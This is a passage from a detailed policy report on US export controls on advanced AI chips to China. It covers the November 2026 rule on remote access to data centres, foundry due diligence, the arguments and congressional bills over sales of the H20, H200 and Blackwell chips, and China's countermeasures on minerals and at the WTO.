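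BIS offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States. It still presumes denial for shipments from Taiwan or any other country, even if the chip and the buyer are the same. A chip made in Taiwan therefore flies to the United States, where the importer pays the duty and the laboratory does its tests, and then back across the Pacific to China, although a direct flight would be much faster.

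If customs officials value an H200 at $30,000, the duty is $7,500, or $3.75 billion on 500,000 chips. A laboratory in Taiwan could make the same measurements, so the detour through the United States makes most sense as a way to collect the duty. It is debatable whether a duty on goods that only pass through the country is a disguised export tax.

The duty and the licensing rule don't cover exactly the same chips. BIS will consider licensing any chip below its two limits, so some chips too weak for the tariff may still qualify for a licence. A chip made and packaged entirely in the United States would also owe no import duty, but that is unlikely while packaging remains in Taiwan.

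### Renting chips outside China

A Chinese company that cannot buy B200s can rent them over a network from a data centre in another country. For years, BIS held that the export regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud. It reached that conclusion in January 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the Washington law firm Wiley.

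The November rule narrows that position by having BIS control the chips used to provide remote access. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, describes the rule less precisely as treating remote access as an export. Anyone who exports or reexports an advanced chip, or transfers one within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know that it will go into a data centre supplying more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies based in Country Group D:5 or Macau. A company counts as based there if its ultimate parent is. Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so sellers can't avoid the requirement just by not asking.

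Congress had meanwhile been considering a separate bill on remote access to chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* discusses the bill and argues that restricting chip rentals changes the nature of the controls, because officials have to track how companies use computing power over time as well as where the chips go.

BIS reviews applications under the November rule case by case. It wants to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models that could help with weapons, cyber-espionage or disinformation. BIS said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (quoted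 in Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026).

The control also applies to chips already abroad. A Thai data centre that bought its chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company needs a licence once the total passes the threshold, even if it had no part in the original export. The control still applies if the chips are built into a foreign-made server, according to law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A foreign product with only a small share of American content is usually exempt from the regulations under the *de minimis* rule, but BIS does not allow that exemption here.

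The rule seems to leave a gap inside the United States. A chip that an American data centre buys at home and never sends abroad is not exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. BIS uses the phrase "wherever located" but refers to "overseas data centers" in its summary, which suggests that Chinese companies can still rent from data centres in the United States.

### How much computing power is 12,000,000 TPP?

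Dividing the threshold by the TPP of an H200 gives the number of chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre can therefore supply Chinese companies with up to 757 H200s, 574 MI325Xs or 334 B200s without a licence.

This is a small installation by the standards of AI companies. The H200s would fill 95 eight-chip servers, which would draw about one megawatt at roughly 10 kilowatts each. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres that could power more than 10 megawatts of advanced AI servers, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI diffusion rule*.

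Known rentals are far larger. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, describes a $1.2 billion deal from December 2025 that gave the Chinese internet company Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider. Those chips total 540 million TPP, or 45 times the threshold. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. If they were B200s, their total was nearly seven times the threshold.

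BIS adds together the computing power of "linked data centers", so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work over them. Data centres are linked if they are on a network and share resources, balance workloads and copy data so that they work as a unit. Two linked sites that each supply 400 H200s to Chinese companies have a combined 12.7 million TPP and need a licence. If the sites are separate, each supplies 6.3 million and neither needs one. Many cloud companies connect all their data centres to some degree, so whether they count as linked depends largely on how BIS interprets the definition.

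It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all of them combined. BIS refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies". Ten unrelated Chinese firms renting 100 H200s each would together exceed the threshold, though none would come close alone. It is safer for an operator to count them together, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider separating computing for Chinese customers from the rest. The firm also expects the threshold and the counting method to be major subjects of public comment.

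TPP measures speed, not total work, so the threshold alone does not account for how long a rental lasts. A company that uses 1,000 H200s for a week exceeds it, while one that uses 700 all year stays below it.

### Recommender systems and deadlines

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could be valuable to companies such as ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, whose business depends on recommendations. But the chips that run a recommender can also train a language model, and an operator may not be able to tell which its customer is doing. The two are also becoming harder to distinguish, because companies increasingly build recommenders with methods borrowed from language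 models.

Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS says those that carry on without one will "face future export restrictions". This wording leaves it unclear whether continuing would itself be a violation or would only make it harder to buy more chips. Operators also need BIS to decide in time, so applying before the deadline may not be enough.

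Shipments on their way when the rule took effect have a separate 30-day grace period, subject to conditions. It ends on 21 December 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The rule is an interim final rule, so it is already in force while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027. BIS could still change the details afterwards.

### Were earlier rentals legal?

The sharpest legal dispute is over whether companies already needed a licence for data centre deals made before November, such as buying chips in 2025 to serve a Chinese customer from Malaysia. Morrison Foerster says BIS made "significant but contestable" statements about the legal status of earlier projects that gave Chinese companies remote access.

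The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can cite its older headquarters test. In the November rule, it describes existing law as requiring a licence for exports "for" companies based in D:5 countries, and calls the new control a "logical extension" of that requirement. Chips that a data centre bought specifically to fill a Chinese company's order might count as exports "for" that company. BIS had also given some warning in its guidance of May 2025. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*, the guidance covered cases in which someone knew that chips would train AI models for Chinese companies, and BIS said that foreign firms could be put on the Entity List for such work even if they had broken no rule.

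The 2009 and 2014 opinions support the cloud companies' position. The companies can also argue that BIS would not have needed a new rule, or offered existing suppliers 90 days, if the old rule had already covered ordinary rentals. Their position seems the stronger one for a data centre that bought chips for general use and later found Chinese customers, but it is weaker for one that built a site around a single Chinese client.

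An illegal export can have consequences beyond fines. Under General Prohibition Ten, nobody may go ahead with a transaction in controlled goods if they know that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. A company that knew the original export was illegal could get into trouble for servicing, financing or reselling the chips years later.

### Licences for five more countries

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS says have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". This requirement depends only on the destination. Singapore, for example, is where Megaspeed is based, a company that American officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

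Chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are excluded, provided the shipments are reported. Stan writes that the American companies must file monthly reports, but Morrison Foerster places the duty on whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips, which may be a different company.

The exclusion removes only the licence requirement for the country. An American company still needs a licence if its data centre supplies too much computing power to Chinese customers. These examples show how the two requirements fit together:

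| Data centre | Use of the chips | Licence under the November rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | 100 H200s for a local bank | Yes, because of the country |
| American-owned, in Malaysia | 100 H200s for a local bank | No, but someone must report the shipment |
| American-owned, in Malaysia | 1,000 H200s rented to Alibaba | Yes, because of the Chinese customer |
| Japanese-owned, in Japan | 1,000 H200s rented to Alibaba | Yes, because of the Chinese customer |
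| Japanese-owned, in Japan | 500 H200s rented to Alibaba | No |

BIS also threatens to restrict imports from countries whose governments tolerate evasion, to require more licences, or to lower those countries' status in the export control system. It may also put companies involved in the evasion on the Entity List.

### A Chinese design at a Taiwanese foundry

A Chinese company can also try to get advanced chips by designing its own and paying TSMC to make them. TSMC then has to work out what the chip is for. It receives the circuit layout but doesn't control where the customer installs the finished chip, and a customer who wants a banned AI chip has a strong incentive to describe it as something else.

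In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due diligence rule. It applies to foundries and to the companies that package and test chips. They must presume that a logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a newer one, is a controlled data centre chip unless they can show that it isn't.

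The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), which amended the rule in April 2026, summarises three ways to overcome the presumption. The first relies on "approved" designers, which a government committee has vetted, the second on "authorized" designers, which meet set criteria, and the third on approved packaging companies.

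Suppose a company in Shanghai asks TSMC to make a 5-nanometre processor and says it is for cars. TSMC uses American tools, so the foreign direct product rule can apply. The process is more advanced than 16 nanometres, so TSMC must presume the processor is a data centre chip, whatever the customer says. It must also find out who owns the customer and check the Entity List.

TSMC would then look for a way to overcome the presumption. The Shanghai company could ask the committee for approval, but a Chinese applicant could hardly count on getting it. It could not become an authorised designer, because BIS intended that status for companies from Taiwan and allied countries. Under the 2025 rule, its best remaining option was to have an approved packaging company certify that the finished chip contained fewer than 30 billion transistors. A phone processor with 20 billion would pass, but an AI chip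 like Nvidia's H100, with 80 billion, would not.

In November BIS removed some of these options for designers in places where AI chips need a licence. Morrison Foerster says the effect depends on where the designer is or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so the Shanghai company would probably gain nothing by opening a design office in Tokyo. The change also affects designers in Singapore, Malaysia and the other three countries that now need licences, even designers with no connection to China.

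If TSMC cannot overcome the presumption, it needs a licence to deliver the chip to Shanghai, and BIS reviews such applications with a presumption of denial. The more lenient policy of January 2026 does not help, because the chip would ship from Taiwan and its design has no American sales to set against the cap. In practice, TSMC would have to turn down the order.

If a foundry made the chip anyway, companies that later used it could also be breaking the rules. Reed Smith reports that in May 2025 BIS warned companies about advanced chips from Chinese developers, which BIS believed had probably been made in violation of American controls. Using them could therefore fall under General Prohibition Ten.

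In April, BIS extended the deadline for designers elsewhere to apply for approved status from 13 April to 31 December 2026. After that date, applicants can count as authorised for 180 days while they wait for a decision.

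## The arguments for and against selling AI chips to China

American politicians and technology executives broadly agree that the United States should stay ahead of China in AI, but they disagree about whether selling chips to China helps. Many members of Congress oppose selling it any advanced AI chips. Nvidia and some of President Trump's advisers argue that sales keep China dependent on American technology. A middle position is to sell chips a generation or more behind the best. The administration has moved between these positions since April 2025, and Congress may soon set part of the policy by law.

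### The case for denying China the chips

The simplest argument against selling American AI chips to China is that its armed forces and intelligence agencies could use them to plan operations, break into computer networks or analyse surveillance data. "You don't give your enemy your best weapons and technologies," Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, told a Washington think tank in June (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, agrees, and told a hearing on 3 December that she had not come across a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

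The January 2026 rule excludes military users, but its certifications face "significant verification challenges", according to Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, quoted in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026). Some of the most likely buyers may also have military ties. The US Defense Department lists Tencent as a "Chinese Military Company", though Tencent disputes the label and the listing doesn't prove that it would share its chips with the military.

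Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told CNN in July 2025 that the Chinese military would not rely on American chips because Washington could cut off the supply. His argument is fair for equipment that needs replacement chips during a war, but less convincing for AI models, which keep working after the supply of new chips stops. It also fits poorly with his argument that Chinese companies would come to depend on the same chips.

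Some argue more broadly that computing power is China's main weakness in AI. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, calls the shortage of advanced chips the "central bottleneck" that keeps China from overtaking the United States. Some Chinese developers agree. In January 2026 Alibaba's top AI scientist put the chance that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI within five years at 20% at most, mainly because of this shortage. Khawam writes that the cap in the January rule would let China buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, about twice the expected output of Chinese factories in 2026. If China bought them all in one year, its supply of new chips would roughly triple.

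Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that denying China chips for a few years would give democracies time to develop powerful AI more carefully and still stay ahead. He has compared selling the chips to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in this policy. The argument assumes that American companies would use the extra time for safety. But they are also racing one another, and a longer lead over China would not slow that race.

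Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, opposes selling any AI chips to China. He wrote after the January rule that no export policy could be "simultaneously permissive, implementable, enforceable, and protective of US national security". If he is right, licence conditions strict enough to protect American security would also stop most sales.

### The case for selling

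Huang is the best-known advocate of sales. In his written testimony for the December hearing, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said the United States is best served when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". In April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

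One argument for selling AI chips to China depends largely on software. Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a set of tools the company has built up over nearly twenty years. They have to adapt code written for CUDA before it runs well on Huawei's chips. Chinese companies have little reason to do that work while they can buy from Nvidia. If they can't, they have to do it, and may then stay with Huawei even if American chips become available again.

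Sales would also take customers from Huawei. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI at the White House, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a stronger reason to build its own. People who share his view say strict controls helped Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, gain market share. Each extra customer brings these companies more money for research, and the customer's engineers find faults in their products. Huang has largely persuaded Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of this argument, at least for less powerful chips, according to Caputo and Curi's *Scoop* (2026), an Axios report based on six unnamed high-level sources.

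Advocates add that Chinese revenue pays for American research. This is the weakest part of their case while demand for AI chips exceeds supply, because Nvidia can sell most of the chips to other buyers, though possibly at a lower price. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) makes this objection about price to a bill that would put American buyers first, and argues that the bill would also speed up China's own AI efforts. The revenue argument would become stronger if the AI boom slowed and Nvidia had chips left over.

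American Action Forum's *The GAIN AI Act in Context* accepts export controls for clear security threats but opposes broad limits on sales. It recommends that Washington put more effort into domestic production and infrastructure.

### Selling chips a generation behind

The middle position is to sell China chips good enough to compete with Huawei's while keeping the best for American companies. Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the United States should withhold its best chips but sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack".

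Huang now defends a version of this in public. He told the December hearing that China should have access to earlier generations of technology so that it stays dependent on American infrastructure, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). In his written statement, he said America should always get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country.

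Officials have not agreed on which chips are old enough to sell to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Trump had made it "very clear" that China should get no Nvidia chips above H100s, according to Catalini and Rugaber's *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026). But Trump had approved sales of the H200, which matches the H100 in total processing performance (TPP) but has more memory.

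An older chip is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because a buyer can make up for it with numbers. The H200 is one generation behind the B200:

36,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 2.3

By their published specifications, 2.3 H200s match one B200. A company using H200s would pay more for chips, electricity and networking, but a rich one could afford that. Limiting the number of chips therefore matters at least as much as limiting how new they are, which is why the cap in the January rule is important.

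The limit on chips sold to China would also have to rise as Huawei improved, because Chinese developers want American chips only if they are better than Huawei's. If the rule were "one generation behind", Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China as soon as a newer generation replaced them. The Biden administration rejected this approach in September 2022, when Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible".

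### What each side has to prove

The argument for sales has three premises:

- Chinese companies that buy American chips will stay dependent on them.
- China's own chips would improve faster if American ones were unavailable.
- The dependence gained matters more than the computing power sold.

Researchers could test the claim that sales make Chinese companies dependent on American chips by tracking whether companies that receive Nvidia chips stop adapting their software for Huawei's. If they keep adapting it, they are using American chips as a stopgap. Even if sales do create dependence, Washington gains leverage only if it can threaten to stop selling, and each threat gives China another reason to find a substitute.

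Whether Nvidia's chip sales to China slow Huawei depends on what limits Huawei's output. If Huawei has unsold chips, Nvidia is taking business from it. If Huawei already sells every chip its suppliers can make, Nvidia's sales cannot reduce Huawei's output this year, although they may lower its prices and discourage investment in later years. Huawei's inventory, prices and delivery times would show which is happening.

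The comparison between dependence and computing power is partly a judgement about values, because people differ on how much risk to accept now for an advantage later. But it also needs a forecast of what China would do with the extra chips, and that brings in the premises for denial:

- Computing power is the main thing holding back Chinese AI.
- China cannot make up the shortage by building, smuggling or renting chips.
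- Stronger Chinese AI would seriously harm American security.
- That harm outweighs any help that denial gives to Chinese chipmakers.

Comparing Chinese developers that have many chips with those that have few would test the claim that computing power holds them back. If the better-supplied developers produce much stronger models, computing power is the constraint. If their models are about equal, talent, data or methods matter more. Testing whether China can fill the gap left by export controls requires counting all of its computing power, including chips abroad.

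The security premise is harder to test because the most important uses would be secret. Chinese military purchasing records could at least show whether the armed forces ask for American chips or models trained on them. The last premise is part forecast and part judgement, as is the comparison between dependence and computing power.

Sales might speed up Chinese AI in 2027 and also weaken Huawei in 2032, so both sides could be right about their facts. The choice depends on when computing power will matter most. Amodei expects the decisive period for AI to come within the next several years, while China still can't make enough good chips. On that assumption, refusing to sell is the better policy. If AI develops more slowly, or a brief lead brings no lasting advantage, the long-term strength of China's chip industry matters more and the case for sales is stronger.

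### The H20, stopped and allowed again

In April 2025 the Trump administration announced a ban on selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay just below US export limits. It reversed the ban in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia's H20, although they might have been expected to rush back if they depended on its chips. It cited security concerns, but Khawam thinks it more likely wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers and hold out for better chips. Either way, Beijing showed that it could limit Chinese companies' dependence on American suppliers.

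Supporters of sales can blame the ban, which had just shown Beijing how suddenly Washington could cut off supplies. This is plausible, but it weakens their own argument. Any later president could also stop sales, so China would be unwise to rely on American chips even if this administration never banned them again.

The revenue share was difficult to defend on security grounds. A 15% payment did not reduce any help the H20 would give the Chinese military, and if the chip would give none, the ban had been unnecessary. Khawam points out that American governments had long treated national security controls as non-negotiable, whereas Trump was using them as a tool of trade policy.

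### The H200 decision

After meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025, Trump said they had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips but not of Nvidia's Blackwells, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, so this was a much bigger concession than the one in July.

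The H200 was also a better test of the argument for sales, because it was powerful enough for Chinese companies to want in large numbers. Beijing still held emergency meetings and told big technology companies to pause their orders. It later approved some imports while reportedly requiring the buyers to purchase Chinese chips as well. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told state media in January that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better", and he expected China to eventually draw level or take the lead as a result. American advocates of sales hope instead for lasting Chinese dependence, although an industry official like Wei has reason to sound confident in public.

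McGuire thinks Beijing's refusals were "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", since Chinese companies badly needed computing power. Few chips arrived for months, and in July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August under case-by-case Chinese import licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

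Sales then grew quickly before stopping. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in its third quarter. Nvidia was no longer shipping them and expected to sell no more of them there, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

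If all of that money bought H200s at $30,000 each, the number of chips was:

$2.4 billion ÷ $30,000 = 80,000

An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, so these sales were less than 3% of the computing power Nvidia shipped worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, but about 60% of what Huawei shipped in that quarter. The small share of Nvidia's shipments weakens the claim that the sales pay for much American research, and the comparison with Huawei weakens the claim that they are too small to matter.

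A single quarter of large sales is too short a period to show whether Chinese developers would have stayed with Nvidia or whether Huawei would have lost ground.

### Commerce against Treasury and the National Security Council

The main dispute within the administration in 2026 was over chips that Chinese companies obtained or used through other countries. Bessent, Secretary of State and national security adviser Marco Rubio, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer wanted to restrict companies they suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, especially Megaspeed in Singapore. Lutnick and Kessler resisted, according to Caputo and Curi.

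Trump approved action in May and again in August, but Commerce did not carry it out. On 5 November the officials raised the issue with Trump in the Oval Office, and he telephoned Elon Musk, who supported the restrictions. Lutnick warned that they would "start a trade war with China". The others answered that China was already doing what he feared, and Trump told them to go ahead. Lutnick then offered to "develop some options", which the others saw as another delay. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick at a meeting earlier that day and did not immediately comment on the other allegations.

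Lutnick's warning is separate from the argument about dependence. A government might believe that Chinese access to chips is dangerous and still hold off on restricting it because China could retaliate. The strength of the warning depends on how much harm China could do and whether delaying restrictions would reduce that harm.

Megaspeed says it takes its duty to comply with American export law extremely seriously.

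The affair drew public attention to Commerce's delay. The day after Huang resigned, Bessent told CNBC that he was frustrated and that four parts of the government had wanted Megaspeed on a control list for months, but that Commerce "has the pen". On 16 November BIS announced the remote access rule, which Treasury and the National Security Council had written. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), citing CNN, reports that McGuire called the rule the "first good-faith effort" in a year and a half to close loopholes in the controls.

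Trump did not take sides in public, saying that one of the two secretaries wanted to be friendly with China, the other wanted "a blow-up", and he understood both. He defended Lutnick's delay as a way to avoid trouble with Beijing. The outcome is therefore poor evidence about which theory of chip sales is right. Officials had also made the same case for restrictions in May and August, and the change in November was mostly in political pressure.

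### Bills in Congress

Congress first tried to limit the new sales with the GAIN AI Act, which Banks and Warren support. The bill would require chipmakers seeking a licence to sell advanced chips to China or other arms-embargoed countries to certify that they had offered the chips to American customers first. ExecutiveGov quoted Warren as saying that small businesses and startups should not have to "wait in line behind China's tech giants".

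The GAIN AI Act is a compromise, since it would allow sales once American demand was met. Critics still thought it too broad. CSIS's *GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers* compared it to the AI Diffusion Rule, which the administration had promised to rescind because of the rule's likely effect on American companies. Sacks urged Senate Republicans to drop the bill, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025).

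The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators removed it from the final version after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia. Banks reintroduced it as a separate bill, and John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, introduced a version in the House. Neither has become law, but the January rule similarly requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders.

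The AI OVERWATCH Act goes further. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it, and his committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026. That version would treat two groups of chips differently:

- For chips at about the level of the H200, Commerce would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before granting a licence. Congress could then pass a resolution to block the sale.
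- For more powerful chips, such as Blackwells, Commerce would have to refuse a licence. It would also have to refuse one for many new chips that companies designed to fall just below the limit.

The power to block individual sales would probably stop few of them. The president could veto a resolution, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. Congress has had a similar power over major arms sales since the 1970s, and none of about 300 resolutions has blocked one. Having to notify Congress would still force an administration to defend each licence before a sale. Sacks opposed the bill and agreed with a social media post that called it an attack on presidential authority.

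In July senators added the AI OVERWATCH Act to their defence bill and cut the Blackwell ban from two years to 18 months, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026). They also added the related Chip Security Act, on tracking chips abroad, and MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment.

Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose consent the negotiators needed. He gave it on 3 December, shortly before Huang testified, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). At the hearing, Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million to lobby against his earlier bill and asked Huang why he now said he supported it. Huang said he did not recall the comment. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang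 hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

The negotiators released the defence bill on 8 December with all three chip measures in it, Techkoll reported. The House Rules Committee was due to consider the bill the next day, before final votes in both chambers. The measures had not become law by 9 December, but they have a good chance of doing so because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

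The Blackwell ban would change little at first, because BIS already presumes it will deny export licenses for those chips. It would mainly stop Trump from offering them to Xi as part of a trade deal. If it takes effect around the end of 2026 and Congress does not extend it, the ban will expire in mid-2028, about six months before Trump leaves office.

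## China's case and its countermeasures

China's government says the United States uses national security as a pretext for holding back a competitor. It has responded with export controls on minerals, action against American chipmakers and heavy state investment in its own chip industry. The mineral controls gave Beijing enough leverage to get one major American export rule suspended in November 2025, but Washington still bans the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China.

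### Beijing's objections

China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the BIS rule on remote access on 17 November 2026, the day after it was announced. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security and interfering in trade between China and other countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Guo called this "long-arm jurisdiction", Beijing's term for applying one country's law to companies in another. The Commerce Ministry said the rule undermined market rules and departed from what the two presidents had agreed, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

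American officials' statements and actions give some support to China's charge about national security. Jake Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead went beyond keeping chips from the Chinese military, and Washington's share of the proceeds from H20 and H200 sales is hard to justify on security grounds. But the harm to Chinese companies does not show that they were the target. A chip that trains a shopping assistant can also train a model for military planning, so any control that works against China's armed forces will also hurt its companies.

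Beijing makes the same argument about AI software. In October 2026 the Commerce Ministry objected when Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). This complaint is weaker, because governments, including China's, commonly restrict what their own agencies buy.

China correctly complains that the American rules apply outside the United States. But it has since written similar rules for minerals, so it can no longer easily object to the principle.

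Beijing's complaint about Taiwan rests instead on its view that the island is part of China, and that Taiwan's government therefore has no right to negotiate the future of the chip industry with a foreign power. On that basis, the Taiwan Affairs Office accuses Taipei of selling out the industry, though TSMC's continued expansion on the island is evidence against the accusation.

### The complaint at the World Trade Organization

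China challenged the October 2022 controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO) that December by requesting consultations, the first step in a formal dispute. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's main treaty on goods, prohibits most export restrictions other than taxes. It also requires members to treat one another equally. A licence requirement aimed at China appears to break both rules.

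The United States defends its controls under Article XXI, which allows a member to take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security in certain circumstances. These include an emergency in international relations and trade in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment. Washington argues that each country may decide for itself whether the article applies. In a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel rejected that reading and held that panels could check whether an emergency existed. In December 2022 another panel found that no such emergency justified American steel tariffs.

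China would therefore have a reasonable chance of defeating a US defence based on an emergency. The clause on military supplies would give the United States a stronger defence, because BIS has said from the start that it wants to keep AI out of Chinese weapons.

Winning its chip complaint at the WTO would bring China little practical benefit. Since December 2019, the WTO's appeal court has had too few judges to hear cases, so a losing government can block a ruling by appealing it. The United States did this in the steel case. The chip complaint has produced no ruling and serves mainly as a public statement of China's position.

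China itself lost a similar case in 2014, when the WTO ruled against its export quotas and duties on rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, lasers and electronics. China dropped the quotas and duties the following year. If another WTO member challenged its current mineral controls, China would probably have to rely on the same security exception that it accuses the United States of abusing.

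### Controls on minerals

China began by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, announcing in July 2023 that exporters of both metals would need licences from August. The announcement came three days after the Netherlands published new limits on exports of chipmaking machines. China produces nearly all of the world's primary gallium. Radio chips, infrared sensors and the optical links in data centres depend on the two metals, but AI processors are mostly silicon and contain little of either.

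On 3 December 2024, one day after BIS announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory, China went further with Announcement No. 46. Its first clause bans exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to American military users. Under the second, China would in principle refuse to export gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to anyone in the United States, and would check buyers of graphite more strictly. China also threatened legal action against people in other countries who passed the goods on to Americans.

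Rare earths give China more leverage, because it has about 90% of the world's refining capacity and more than 60% of mining, according to The Northern Miner's *Trump leaves Beijing with no rare earth deal confirmed* (2026). In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven of them and for magnets that contain them. It did this in retaliation for Trump's tariffs, not for chip controls, but one of the seven is yttrium, which makers of chip-etching machines use to coat the inside of the chambers.

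To get a licence, a Chinese exporter sends the Commerce Ministry the contract, a technical description of the goods and documents from the foreign buyer on who will use them and how. The ministry has 45 working days, or about nine weeks, to decide. A factory with six weeks of stock could run out three weeks before approval arrived. Beijing can therefore put pressure on a country by processing applications slowly, without announcing a ban. The ministry can also make trade easier by issuing general licences, which cover repeated shipments to the same customer.

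On 9 October 2025 China announced much broader controls on rare earths, batteries and industrial diamonds. Some applied to goods made abroad. A foreign-made magnet would need a Chinese licence if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value, which is 20 cents' worth in a $200 Japanese magnet. The controls also covered certain goods made with Chinese rare-earth technology, much as the American foreign direct product rule covers chips made with American tools. China planned to review case by case any sales for use in making chips at 14 nanometres or below.

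| Chinese control | Introduced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | August 2023 | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to American military users | December 2024 | In force |
| General ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | April 2025 | In force |
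| Wider controls on rare earths, batteries and superhard materials | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Stricter review of drone exports to the United States | August 2026 | In force |

*China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) gives the dates for the general ban, and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the military ban remains. The October package consists of six notices, and Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) lists their numbers.

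### Micron, Nvidia and Chinese chips

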